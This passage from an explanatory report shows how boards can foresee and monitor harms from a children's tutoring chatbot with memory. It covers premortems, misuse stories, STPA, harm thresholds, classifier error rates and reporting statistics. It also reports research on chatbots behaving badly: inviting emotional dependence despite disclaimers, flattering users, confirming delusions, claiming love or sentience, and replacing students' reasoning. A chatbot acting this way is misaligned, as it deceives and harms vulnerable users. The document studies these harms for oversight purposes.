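Klein designed the exercise for projects that might fail, but an AI product can sell well and still do harm. The chair therefore has to describe a different future: "It is a year after release. Memory is popular, schools have renewed their contracts, and the chatbot has seriously harmed some of the children who use it. How did that happen?" MITRE's *Premortem Tool* (2018), a worksheet for such sessions, adds useful questions, including "Who knew we'd fail?" and "How will we know we failed?" The answers to the second question can go straight into the harm list as signs.

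In an experiment that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989, people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had already happened. Supporters of premortems often misreport this, as Klein does, as people becoming 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons. Collins points out in *The premortem* that nobody assessed whether the reasons were any good. Treating the event as certain also mattered more than placing it in the past, so the chair should say that children have been harmed, not that they might be.

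Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the full method in 2010. They asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 flu, using one of five procedures. According to Collins, the premortem reduced students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. These results are about confidence, and a less confident team does not necessarily have a better plan. The recovery also suggests that directors who have just listed some fixes may feel safer than they should.

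Better evidence comes from an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), which Collins describes. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six, and each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams held a premortem and the others brainstormed. Expert judges, who did not know which method a team had used, scored every risk for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found more risks that scored highly on both, and were better at spotting the rare, severe problems that people had missed in the real project on which the exercise was based. The experiment had only about 20 teams and one scenario, so it needs repeating, but it did assess the quality of the ideas.

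People can also use a premortem to excuse themselves. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 participants, who predicted basketball and fantasy football results or set goals for their health or for solving anagrams. Those who imagined failure became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined success, but they also blamed more of the failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. These were individuals thinking about their own performance, so a board might behave differently. Still, a company could easily blame abusers, careless schools and inattentive parents. Whenever someone names an outside cause, the chair should ask what the company did that allowed it.

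Premortems are good for bringing out what people already know but have not said, including harm that occurs when nobody misuses the product and nothing malfunctions. They also tend to favour vivid stories, because explaining how an imagined event happened often makes it seem more likely. To counter this, the chair can ask everyone to write down one harm too mundane to make the news, and ask how many users each harm would affect. A director might then write that pupils gradually stop attempting hard problems because the chatbot remembers when they tend to give up.

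Directors can do the writing for a premortem before they meet. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, compared students who did the exercise alone with students who did it in groups, and found no significant difference in how much their confidence changed. With 43 students, the study could easily have missed a small difference.

### Misuse stories

Software teams often describe a feature from the user's point of view: "As a pupil, I want the tutor to remember what I found hard, so that I don't have to explain it again." A misuse story has the same form but takes the point of view of someone who wants to cause harm: "As a boy who knows a classmate's password, I want to ask her tutor what she has been upset about, so that I can humiliate her."

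To write a misuse scenario, the team picks a person with a motive and decides what access that person has. Engineers then trace what the product would do at each step and look for the easiest place to stop the abuse. For example, a boy who knows a girl's password could log in as her, ask "What do you know about me?" and read the answer. He needs no technical skill, and a test for malfunctions wouldn't catch the problem because the product's memory is working correctly. The engineers might decide to ask for the password again before showing anything personal. Since the boy knows the password, a code sent to a parent's phone would be safer.

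Developers seem to need prompting to think this way. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks that developers describe when they publish AI models with incidents in the news. Malicious use accounted for 22% of the incidents, but only 4% of the risks developers mentioned and 17% of those researchers mentioned. Incident records are biased towards dramatic events, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between the incidents and the developers' risks. A possible reason comes from *Farsight*, where most participants, before getting any help, looked for harm by thinking about how the technology might fail.

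Abusers could use a collection of misuse stories as instructions, so the technical details can stay with the security team. Directors need to know the motive, the victim and the correction in each story.

### System-theoretic process analysis

Some harm occurs even though nobody intends it and every part works as designed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, to find such cases. It treats safety as a control problem, in which someone acts on a system, receives feedback about its state, and acts again. An accident can happen when an action is wrong for the situation, often because the feedback was missing, late or false. On the 737 MAX, for example, a faulty sensor gave false feedback.

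The analysis has four steps:

1. Engineers name the losses they want to prevent, such as harm to a pupil's mental health, and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. For the chatbot it would include the pupil, parents, teachers, the software that manages memory, and the company's own staff.
3. They take each control action in turn and ask how it could cause harm.
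4. They look for the reasons why that might happen, including false beliefs that a controller could hold.

The third step uses a fixed set of questions. Applied to one action, deleting something from the chatbot's memory, they could produce these answers:

| How the action could go wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when they need to | Only parents have a delete button, and the pupil's secret concerns a parent |
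| Someone takes it when it causes harm | A bully using the pupil's account deletes a threat before the safety team sees it |
| It comes too late or in the wrong order | The chatbot mentions a painful remark an hour after the pupil deleted it |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | Deletion removes the remark but leaves a summary that the chatbot wrote from it |

The engineers might look for causes and find that the screen shows "deleted" as soon as the pupil presses the button, whether or not the server has finished. This incorrect feedback can lead the pupil to believe the deletion is complete before it is. A premortem could have found this problem only if somebody happened to think of it, whereas engineers using STPA find it by working through every action in the diagram.

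The method takes days, so a board can't do it in a meeting. Engineers should do the analysis and bring directors the diagram and the most serious findings. Directors can then check whether the diagram shows any feedback reaching the board and who can stop the product. STPA also depends on what the engineers include, so if they leave out a classmate with a stolen password, they won't find the harm he could cause.

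### The tabletop exercise

In a tabletop exercise, people rehearse an incident by talking it through. A facilitator reads out events in order, with times, and the participants explain what they would do, using the company's real documents, contact lists and powers. Sandlin and colleagues describe one company that took its directors through a simulated crisis about a lawsuit alleging discrimination by AI. The exercise exposed gaps in the company's procedures and ways the board could improve its oversight.

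A lawsuit comes long after a harm first appears, so the tutoring company would do better to rehearse the first day. The facilitator might start the scenario at nine on a Saturday morning, when a mother posts screenshots of the chatbot reminding her son of a remark he had deleted. At ten, two schools call. At eleven, the engineer on duty confirms the fault. She can turn off the chatbot's memory, but doing so will also erase lesson plans that thousands of teachers have saved. She doesn't know whether she needs permission from the chief executive, who is on a long flight.

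The facilitator chose the harm beforehand, but the rehearsal showed that the planned correction would cause damage of its own and that nobody had clear authority to make it. Such problems are easy to miss in a written plan, where "turn memory off" looks like a single step. An exercise can still make participants look better prepared than they are, because they tend to imagine engineers who make few mistakes and parents who wait for an answer. The company should also test turning memory off on a copy of the product.

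### Suggestions from language models

AI models can also suggest harms quickly and cheaply. In the *Farsight* experiment, 42 people who build AI prototypes listed possible harms of four products. Some used tools in which a language model suggested uses, the people affected and possible harms, while others used a written guide. People listed about four more harms per product with the tools than with the guide. This comparison is biased towards the tools, because people could adopt the model's suggestions. But when they later worked unaided, those who had used the tools still listed 2.4 to 3 more harms than they had before, while those who had used the guide did not improve.

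On average, raters did not judge the extra harms to be more likely or more severe, but they agreed so little that a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. The suggestions also prompted people to add their own ideas. One participant saw "teachers" among the people the maths tutor might affect and added that teachers might struggle to fit the tutor into their lessons.

A newer tool, *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), matches a new product with similar cases in a collection of 2,034 AI incidents, comparing features such as the technology, the users and the type of output. For a digital wallet, it picked an incident in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations, while a simpler method that compared only the wording of the descriptions picked a dispute about training data. The AI model GPT-4o rated the tool's choice more relevant in 86% of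 246 comparisons. GPT-4o also supplied the ratings used to train the tool, so its judgements might favour the tool, but one of the researchers made the same choice as GPT-4o in 43 of 50 sampled pairs.

Tang and colleagues also had 21 people use the tool. Afterwards, the participants rated their own risk plans higher on all 11 measures. The study had no control group, and people who have just spent an hour revising a plan tend to think it has improved. The tool can mainly give a board better material to read before the meeting.

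Models are less suited to judging how serious a risk is. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that five models consistently rated cybersecurity risks lower than the 50 people in the study did. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used a model to simulate a panel of experts, who differed from each other less than human experts did. A board that consulted such a panel could mistake one model's opinion for a consensus. Directors should write their own lists of risks before consulting a model, so that it adds to their ideas instead of replacing them. People should then rank the risks.

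### A session on the memory update

Suppose the tutoring company's board meets six weeks before the planned release. The engineers have done their STPA and the security team has brought its misuse stories, so the draft list already includes both the bully with the password and the failed deletion. The chair starts with a premortem.

The clinician reads out hers: a lonely girl of twelve tells the chatbot about her day every evening, it remembers all of it, and by spring she has stopped ringing her friends. A product manager replies that the chatbot always tells pupils it is only software. That reminder may not be enough. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) describes a conversation in which a simulated user complained to Gemini 3.7 Flash about an unhelpful sister. The model first explained how its responses differed from human understanding, but when the user pressed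 it, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". One simulated conversation cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that a chatbot can give a disclaimer and still invite dependence. The board adds emotional dependence to the list.

One of the teachers worries that her school would use the chatbot's memory to help decide grades, because the school has no better record of who did the work. Nobody at the company had thought of this, because engineers designed the memory to choose the next exercise. Using it for grades would penalise pupils who ask for help. It could also reward pupils for reasoning the chatbot did for them, since *ImpactBench* found that models can replace a student's own reasoning even while they follow other rules against cheating.

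By the end of the meeting the harm list has four rows:

| Harm | Sign | Threshold | Correction | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child becomes emotionally dependent on the chatbot | Long talks unrelated to schoolwork on five or more evenings a week | Twice the share found among pupils without memory, for two weeks running | Limit memory to schoolwork | Head of child safety |
| A school uses the memory for grading | Teachers download many pupils' records just before reports are due | One confirmed school | Block that school's downloads and explain why | Head of school accounts |
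| Someone else reads what a pupil confided | A new device asks what the chatbot knows about the pupil | One confirmed case | Hide personal remarks from all new devices until a parent approves them | Head of security |
| The chatbot uses something a pupil deleted | A daily automatic check finds deleted text in a reply | One case that an engineer confirms | Turn memory off for everyone until engineers fix it | Engineer on duty |

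The thresholds differ because a single case is stronger evidence for some harms than for others. One confirmed failure to delete shows that the delete function is unreliable, but one lonely child talking to the chatbot every evening shows very little, since she might have done so even if the chatbot had no memory. For that row, the company has to compare groups, and a statistician should check that the difference is too large to be chance.

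The clinician then asks how many children the update could harm before the company reaches the threshold for dependence. Suppose that 1% of pupils using the chatbot without memory already talk to it that often. If all 2 million users got memory at once, the number of such pupils would rise from 20,000 to 40,000 by the time the company reached the threshold. If only 5% of users got it at first, the number would rise from 1,000 to 2,000. The board therefore asks for a staged rollout, in which the company releases the update to a small share of users and widens it if nothing goes wrong. With the same threshold, about 1,000 additional children would show the sign before anyone acted, compared with 20,000 if everyone got the update at once.

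The rehearsal of the Saturday incident leads to two more decisions. Directors delay the release by a month so that engineers can separate the memory switch from teachers' lesson plans. They also let the engineer on duty turn memory off without asking anyone, provided that she tells the chair within a day. She may sometimes turn it off unnecessarily, and pupils would lose a convenience for a weekend, but the board prefers this to waiting for a flight to land.

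### Records and rituals

The company's lawyers may dislike the harm list because, if a child is hurt in a way it describes, the family could use it in court to show that the company had foreseen the danger. In shareholder suits, the same list would probably help the directors, as Boeing's risk records did in 2026. In either kind of suit, the list is most damaging if nobody acted on it.

Some companies try to keep papers from these discussions confidential by having a lawyer run the meeting. Legal privilege generally protects requests for legal advice, and a lawyer's presence does not turn a safety meeting into such a request. The engineer on duty also needs access to the list of possible harms, including on weekends. It is more workable for the minutes to record what the board decided and why, without including every speculative scenario discussed. Once a lawsuit looks likely, the company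 must keep whatever notes it has.

A harm list can also turn into paperwork that nobody reads. Rao and colleagues examined some 460,000 "model cards", the descriptions that developers publish alongside AI models on the site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact duplicates. Nearly 53,000 still had the template's request to fill in the details. Many of these models are adaptations of others and may share their risks, and many of their developers have no board. But people will often copy old answers if a form lets them, so a board that asks only whether the harm list exists will probably receive last year's list with a new date.

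The chair can make copying harder by comparing the list with events. After each incident, directors should ask whether the harm was on the list, whether its warning sign appeared, and how long the owner took to act. Between incidents, they can pick a row without warning and watch its owner carry out the correction on a copy of the product.

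## What counts as evidence of harm, and what monitoring can see

Every row of the tutoring company's harm list depends on somebody noticing a sign and interpreting it correctly. Suppose a month after the memory update, a mother writes in to say that her daughter talks to the chatbot every evening and has stopped seeing her friends. Her letter is a signal, which is information that suggests a product may be causing harm, before anyone has established the cause. If the company then finds that pupils who have the memory feature are more likely to talk to the chatbot every evening than pupils who don't, it has an association. It has established memory as a cause only if it has good reason to think those pupils would have behaved differently without the feature.

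An association between memory and loneliness can have other explanations. If pupils chose whether to turn memory on, lonely pupils may have been more likely to do so. If the company instead picks at random who gets the update first, the two groups should be alike in other respects. A difference in loneliness too large to attribute to chance is then good evidence that memory caused it, but most evidence about released products is much weaker.

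### More harm or more users

The number of reported harms can rise because a product has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because people have become more willing to report harm. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these causes for Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimated that chatbots encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But conversations on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share in which this happened fell from 60% to 33%.

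These figures are quite uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of bad replies by multiplying the number of conversations by failure rates based on OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and assumed that other companies' chatbots failed equally often. The improvement therefore mostly reflects OpenAI's assessment of its own models. OpenAI also measured those rates on deliberately difficult conversations and warned that they do not represent ordinary use, so the true totals are probably lower. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty, they found only a 59% chance that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen.

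Public incident databases can mislead even more. The OECD's database, which collects news reports, had 8 entries matching the question about self-harm in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. One of the 2025 entries in another database, the AI Incident Database, was OpenAI's own statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Largely because of that entry and one other, the estimated number of harms rose from 2 to at least 10,000. A company that publishes a frank statistic can therefore look far worse than one that publishes nothing.

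These databases are more useful for learning how a harm happens than how often it happens. The number of genuine cases on record is only a minimum for the true total. For cyberattacks and deepfake scams, Mengesha and colleagues concluded that public data could not show whether the problem was getting worse, partly because failed attacks go unreported. If nobody has looked for cases of a harm, it is better for a board report to list the number as "unknown" than as zero.

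### Complaints, clinics and newspapers

Complaints are the easiest evidence to collect. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* invites people to press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beside an answer or write to a safety address. A complaint can reveal a kind of harm that nobody thought to look for, which automated checks rarely do. But complaints can miss harmful conversations that users find satisfying. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that could distort users' beliefs or take over their personal decisions, and found that users gave them a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that relied only on these ratings might conclude that such conversations were going well.

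Users and the people around them report different signs of harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) compares 95 first-hand reports with 90 from relatives and other observers. Observers described a loss of insight in 60% of their reports, compared with 22% of first-hand ones, and grandiose beliefs in 46%, compared with 20%. Users more often reported being unable to stop using the chatbot (21% against 4%). Both groups chose to come forward, so the percentages don't describe chatbot users in general, but they suggest that a complaints form open only to account holders would miss people who no longer realise that something is wrong. The tutoring company should also accept complaints from parents, teachers and friends.

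Clinicians can judge a patient's illness better than a developer can, but only if the patient comes to them and mentions the chatbot. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* found that 19% of the young Americans surveyed had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 63% had told nobody, and 92% had found the advice at least somewhat helpful. Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, describes a 29-year-old woman who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her therapist never saw those conversations, which were available as evidence after she died.

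Journalists find cases that clinics and companies miss, and they tend to find the worst ones. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) covers 71 news articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with full information on severity, 35 were about suicides. Just over half of those 61 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and only one drew on police or medical records. A complete chat log shows what the chatbot wrote, but the reporter may still know little about the person's earlier illness.

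Complete logs can show how a conversation changed over weeks. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses logs from people who reported being harmed. Every participant's chatbot had professed love or close friendship and had misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient. Conversations with such messages ran about twice as long as those without them, but longer conversations also give a chatbot more chances to produce any kind of message. Without logs from people who were not harmed, it is unclear whether these messages are a warning sign or something that most heavy users see.

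Lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal records, including evidence of what its staff knew and when. But they are slow, the first filings give only one side's account, and a settlement can end a case before a court has tested the claims. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported in February that a California court had combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding, and that more cases were coming. OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement because early filings often leave out relevant circumstances. The request is fair, although OpenAI is the defendant and holds many of the missing facts.

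### Automated checks and false alarms

Developers can't have people read 10 million conversations a week, so they use classifiers, AI models that sort conversations into categories. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which fast classifiers check messages in real time, slower and more thorough ones examine whatever the fast ones flag, and other software searches stored records for patterns that both missed. People then review some of the results.

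Suppose that 100 of the tutoring chatbot's 10 million weekly conversations are harmful. A classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each week it produces 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, the company needs 21 full-time reviewers, who may well start to skim because nearly all the conversations they read are harmless.

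The company can make the classifier stricter, or add a second one to check the first one's alarms:

| Arrangement | Harmful conversations caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Stricter setting, which catches 50% and wrongly flags 0.001% | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| Original, then a second classifier that catches 90% and wrongly passes 1% | 81 | 100 | 45% |

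The calculated improvement from adding the second classifier depends on the two making unrelated mistakes. If the first misclassifies a pupil's essay on *Romeo and Juliet*, the second may too, particularly if the same developer trained both on similar examples.

The company also cannot reliably detect a rise in harm by watching the total number of flagged conversations. If harmful conversations doubled to 200, the original classifier would flag about 10,180 conversations instead of 10,090. Chance alone could easily move the weekly total by 100 in either direction, so the doubling would be very hard to see.

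The company would also struggle to check that its classifier catches 90%. In this example, the ten missed cases are among almost 10 million conversations nobody has flagged. If staff read 10,000 of those at random, they would have about a 1% chance of finding even one. They would learn more by running the classifier on conversations they already know to be harmful, which is another reason to value complaints. However, those conversations won't cover harms that nobody has recognised yet.

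How much a false alarm matters depends on what the company does with it. Anthropic's classifier for suicide and self-harm triggers a banner with helpline numbers, and it is designed to flag fictional scenes about these subjects too. Seeing the banner does a novelist almost no harm. If the same alarm sent a message to a pupil's parents, the company would need far better evidence.

People remain an important source of evidence of harm, even where software monitors everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents included technical faults. Software is unlikely to do better at detecting changes in a person's life, such as a child no longer calling her friends.

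### How common are signs of distress?

The best-known figures come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, compared with the 0.07% already mentioned for psychosis or mania. Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, each of the first two groups had about 1.2 million people and the third about 560,000. Some people fall into more than one group. If the tutoring chatbot's users resembled ChatGPT's, 3,000 of them would show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent every week.

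OpenAI called these estimates initial and warned that they could change materially as its methods improved. Its clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time on whether the chatbot's replies were acceptable. More importantly, the percentages measure distress among users rather than harm caused by the product, and the chatbot may even have persuaded some of these people to call a doctor. To estimate the product's effect, researchers would need to know what happened to similar people who didn't use it.

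Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring the chatbot's part in the harm. They studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 using Clio, Anthropic's tool for analyzing conversations without showing them to researchers. One model removed conversations that were plainly irrelevant. A stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" and wrote short descriptions of what had happened. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and the researchers read summaries of the groups.

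Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, which includes both confirming delusions and inventing information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software work. An average over all conversations would therefore hide most of the problem in a product that people use mainly for work.

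The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018%. They consider these figures minimums because people who regret following advice may not return to say so. The classifier could also have missed or misjudged cases. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale, since "moderate" and "severe" count as agreement.

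Anthropic's earlier work on emotional conversations had seemed more reassuring, because users' messages became more positive as the conversations went on. Anthropic took this as a sign that Claude does not reinforce negative patterns. The thumbs-up result weakens that inference, since users may also feel better when a chatbot confirms a delusion, such as the belief that they are prophets.

Newer research shows how much a rate depends on the definition used. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied two definitions to the same 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. The share that qualified was 0.21% when the definition required a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, and 4.90% when any mention of mental health was enough. Similarly, *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for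 Mental Health Support* reports that Anthropic classified about 6% of a million conversations from March and April 2026 as requests for personal guidance, a category that includes many people who only want a second opinion.

McBain and colleagues' classifier wrongly flagged about 5% of unrelated conversations in a test against human ratings. If that rate held across the collection, false alarms could account for most of the 4.90%. The same rate would produce 500,000 false alarms a week on the tutoring chatbot. A company should therefore publish its definition and error rates beside any percentage. It should also recalculate old figures when it changes its method, because a change to the classifier's instructions could otherwise look like a fall in distress.

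### What drug regulators do with incomplete reports

Drug regulators have long worked with incomplete reports. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, but they don't report the times a drug caused no trouble. As *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains, regulators therefore can't calculate a drug's risk from these reports alone. Instead, they check whether a particular side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about that drug.

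Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, set out the calculation. Suppose that 5% of the tutoring chatbot's users have memory, and the company receives these complaints:

| | About emotional dependence | About anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils with memory | 30 | 270 |
| Pupils without memory | 40 | 1,960 |

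Dependence accounts for 30 of 300 complaints about pupils with memory, or 10%, and for 40 of 2,000 complaints about the others, or 2%. The proportional reporting ratio is 10% divided by 2%, or 5. By one common rule, a combination deserves attention if it has at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. Chi-square grows as chance becomes a less plausible explanation for the gap, and here it is about 54.

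The ratio is useful because a general rise in complaints doesn't affect it. It can still raise false alarms or miss real harm. A newspaper story about children who depend on chatbots with memory could prompt more parents to report that problem, which would raise the ratio without any new harm. If a fault in the memory feature deleted homework and brought in 1,200 more complaints, those about dependence would make up only 30 of 1,500, or 2%. The ratio would drop to 1 and no longer indicate a problem, although the same 30 children would still be in trouble.

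A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate. Cutroneo and colleagues insist that experts then read the individual reports and check whether the problem is new, whether the timing fits and whether something else could explain it. They complain that many researchers publish studies without this step and treat the ratio as a measure of risk, which some specialists call "pharmacovigilance syndrome".

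The tutoring company can go further than a drug regulator because it knows how many people use each version. Complaints about dependence are about 14 times as frequent per pupil among the 100,000 with memory as among the 1.9 million without it. However, pupils with memory make nearly three times as many complaints overall, perhaps because people write in about anything new. Adjusting for this leaves a fivefold difference, which is the reporting ratio. Both figures are useful because extra complaints about a new feature can inflate the first, while the second can hide a harm that raises complaints of every kind.

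The method suits chatbots less well in other respects. Drug reports use a standard vocabulary for side effects, while AI incidents have no agreed categories. A drug's formula usually stays the same, but a developer may change a chatbot several times before anyone has enough complaints to compare. Drug reports also work best for serious conditions that are rare but often caused by medicines when they do occur, such as certain dangerous heart rhythms. Loneliness and suicidal thoughts have many causes, so a few more reports of them are hard to interpret. Reports of a chatbot quoting a remark that a pupil has deleted are easier to interpret, since almost nothing but a fault in the product could cause it.

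### Harm the developer never hears about

Suppose a school builds the tutoring model into its own homework app. The mother of a distressed pupil complains to the teacher, who tells the school's IT staff, and they turn the feature off for her son. The school has handled the complaint reasonably well, but the developer never hears about it, and the same fault remains in 400 other schools. The developer may see all of that school's pupils as a single account.

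Contracts can further limit what the developer can monitor. Some customers, especially those handling sensitive information, require a no-retention contract, under which the developer deletes each message after the model processes it. A classifier may still be able to check messages as they pass, if the contract allows it. But when a parent complains three weeks later, the developer has no record to examine, and it cannot search old conversations for a newly discovered harm. The tutoring company can ask schools to keep their own records and pass on serious complaints, though a school that fears blame may be slow to do so.

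A developer that publishes its model's files cannot monitor how the model is used afterward, because anyone can modify it and run it privately. Bengio and colleagues report that modified versions of image generators released this way have become the most common tools for making sexual images of children with AI. The original developers receive no logs of that use.

Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single organisation can see all the warning signs, because they are scattered among developers, cloud providers, customers and the public. Aviation and other mature industries also collect reports of near misses, in which something went wrong but nobody was hurt. AI has no widely used system for this.

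Companies' public accounts of their monitoring are uneven too. Sidhu and colleagues searched the published safety frameworks of 11 AI companies for explicit commitments to particular practices. Eight offered rewards for reporting faults, usually security flaws. Six had channels for reporting problems, and six clearly described monitoring their models' outputs. About half had a dedicated process for investigating incidents. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA described ways to trace or monitor AI once it reaches other companies' products or the wider public. Meta's framework mainly covered work done before release.

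This survey measures disclosure, and a company may do more than it publishes. For example, the survey rates OpenAI's output monitoring as vague, although OpenAI has published its classifiers' estimates elsewhere. Still, customers and directors cannot rely on a practice that nobody has described. A director of the tutoring company could go through the same list with its managers and ask which checks cover pupils who use the chatbot through a school's own app.

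### The privacy objection

Monitoring means examining conversations that people believed were private. The privacy objection is strongest for the users whom monitoring is supposed to protect. Many young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice have told nobody else, and some will stop confiding in anyone if they learn that staff may read what they write. Stored conversations can also leak, or reach a parent from whom a child needed to hide them. Removing names only partly protects users. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that people can sometimes recover sensitive details from supposedly anonymous data.

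A company can often learn what it needs without reading individual conversations. Sharma and colleagues saw summaries of groups of conversations, with no verbatim quotations, and these were enough to show that Claude had been confirming some users' delusions. But privacy rules limited them to one conversation at a time, so they could not follow a person over the several weeks in which emotional dependence develops. To look for signs of dependence, the tutoring company could have software count the evenings on which each pupil chats about things other than schoolwork, and keep the count without the text.

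A company can also respond to danger without anyone reading the conversation, as Anthropic does with its helpline banner. Staff need to read a conversation when someone reports a particular harm, and they can usually ask for permission then. Anthropic has separate procedures for concerns raised by users or third parties rather than by its automated checks. A family that has complained will often agree to share the transcript, although a pupil may have good reasons for not wanting a parent to see it.

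These replies justify a good deal of automated counting but much less human reading. The conflict remains, because an investigator wants complete records and a privacy officer wants as few as possible. Deleting conversations after 30 days limits what a thief or a curious employee could find at the tutoring company. But when a mother complains six weeks after the update, the company will already have deleted the conversations from the first days, when her daughter's habits may have begun to change.

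## When evidence is strong enough to act, and who decides

The tutoring company may never learn for certain why the girl stopped seeing her friends, but it still has to decide what to do about memory. It has made part of that decision in advance, because each threshold on its harm list commits it to a particular action. For emotional dependence, the threshold is twice the usual share of pupils who often have long evening talks unrelated to schoolwork.

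A target is a result the company hopes to achieve, such as answering every complaint within two days. Missing it doesn't commit anyone to a particular response. Under case-by-case judgement, people decide how to respond to the evidence once they have seen it. Some thresholds still require a lot of judgement. OpenAI tells the police about users who pose "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, and somebody has to decide which risks are credible.

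### Why fix a threshold in advance?

Managers can agree more easily on a fair standard for judging evidence before release, when they don't know what the evidence will show. By the time harm appears, the memory feature may be bringing in subscriptions that they will want to protect. They will also have sunk costs, meaning money and effort they cannot get back whatever they decide. A team that has spent a year building the feature will be tempted to check the data again before acting.

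A warning can also go unaddressed when many people see it, because each can assume that another is dealing with it. General unease rarely stops a launch. For example, OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 although some testers were uneasy about it. Inaction is harder to excuse when a company sets a threshold for acting and names the person responsible for it.

Fixed thresholds have drawbacks too. They cover only the harms that somebody foresaw, and staff may feel free to ignore a harm that has no threshold. People can also game them. A manager who wants to keep memory running could reclassify talks about a bad day at school as schoolwork, which would weaken the warning sign. "Twice the usual share" also sounds more scientific than it is. The board picked the number in a meeting, and staying at 1.9 times the usual share doesn't make the product safe.

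These are good reasons to let people act before a threshold is reached, but they don't justify ignoring it afterwards. Once a threshold is reached, the company can require the owner to act or explain the delay to the board in writing. Someone outside the product team should do the counting. For harms not on the list, a general rule could require staff to send any credible report of serious injury to the head of child safety the same day.

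### How much evidence is enough?

A simple rule from decision theory helps to set the threshold for acting. Let *p* be the probability that the update causes the harm, *H* the loss from leaving it in place if it does, and *C* the loss from correcting it if it does not.

Leaving the update alone has an expected loss of *p* × *H*. Correcting it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *C*. Correction is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *H*) > *C*, so the company should act when

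*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

Suppose turning memory off for nine weeks would cost $100,000 (*C*) in refunds and disrupted lessons if memory were harmless, while leaving it on would do $900,000 (*H*) of harm if it were not. *H* is nine times *C*, so a 10% probability that memory is harmful is enough to justify turning it off.

| Loss from leaving a harmful update in place | Probability needed to act |
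|---|---|
| A quarter of the cost of a needless correction | 80% |
| Equal to it | 50% |
| 9 times as large | 10% |
| 99 times as large | 1% |

Researchers often call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as striking less than 5% of the time. This convention limits false discoveries, but it is a poor threshold for correcting a product because it doesn't account for the consequences of a mistake.

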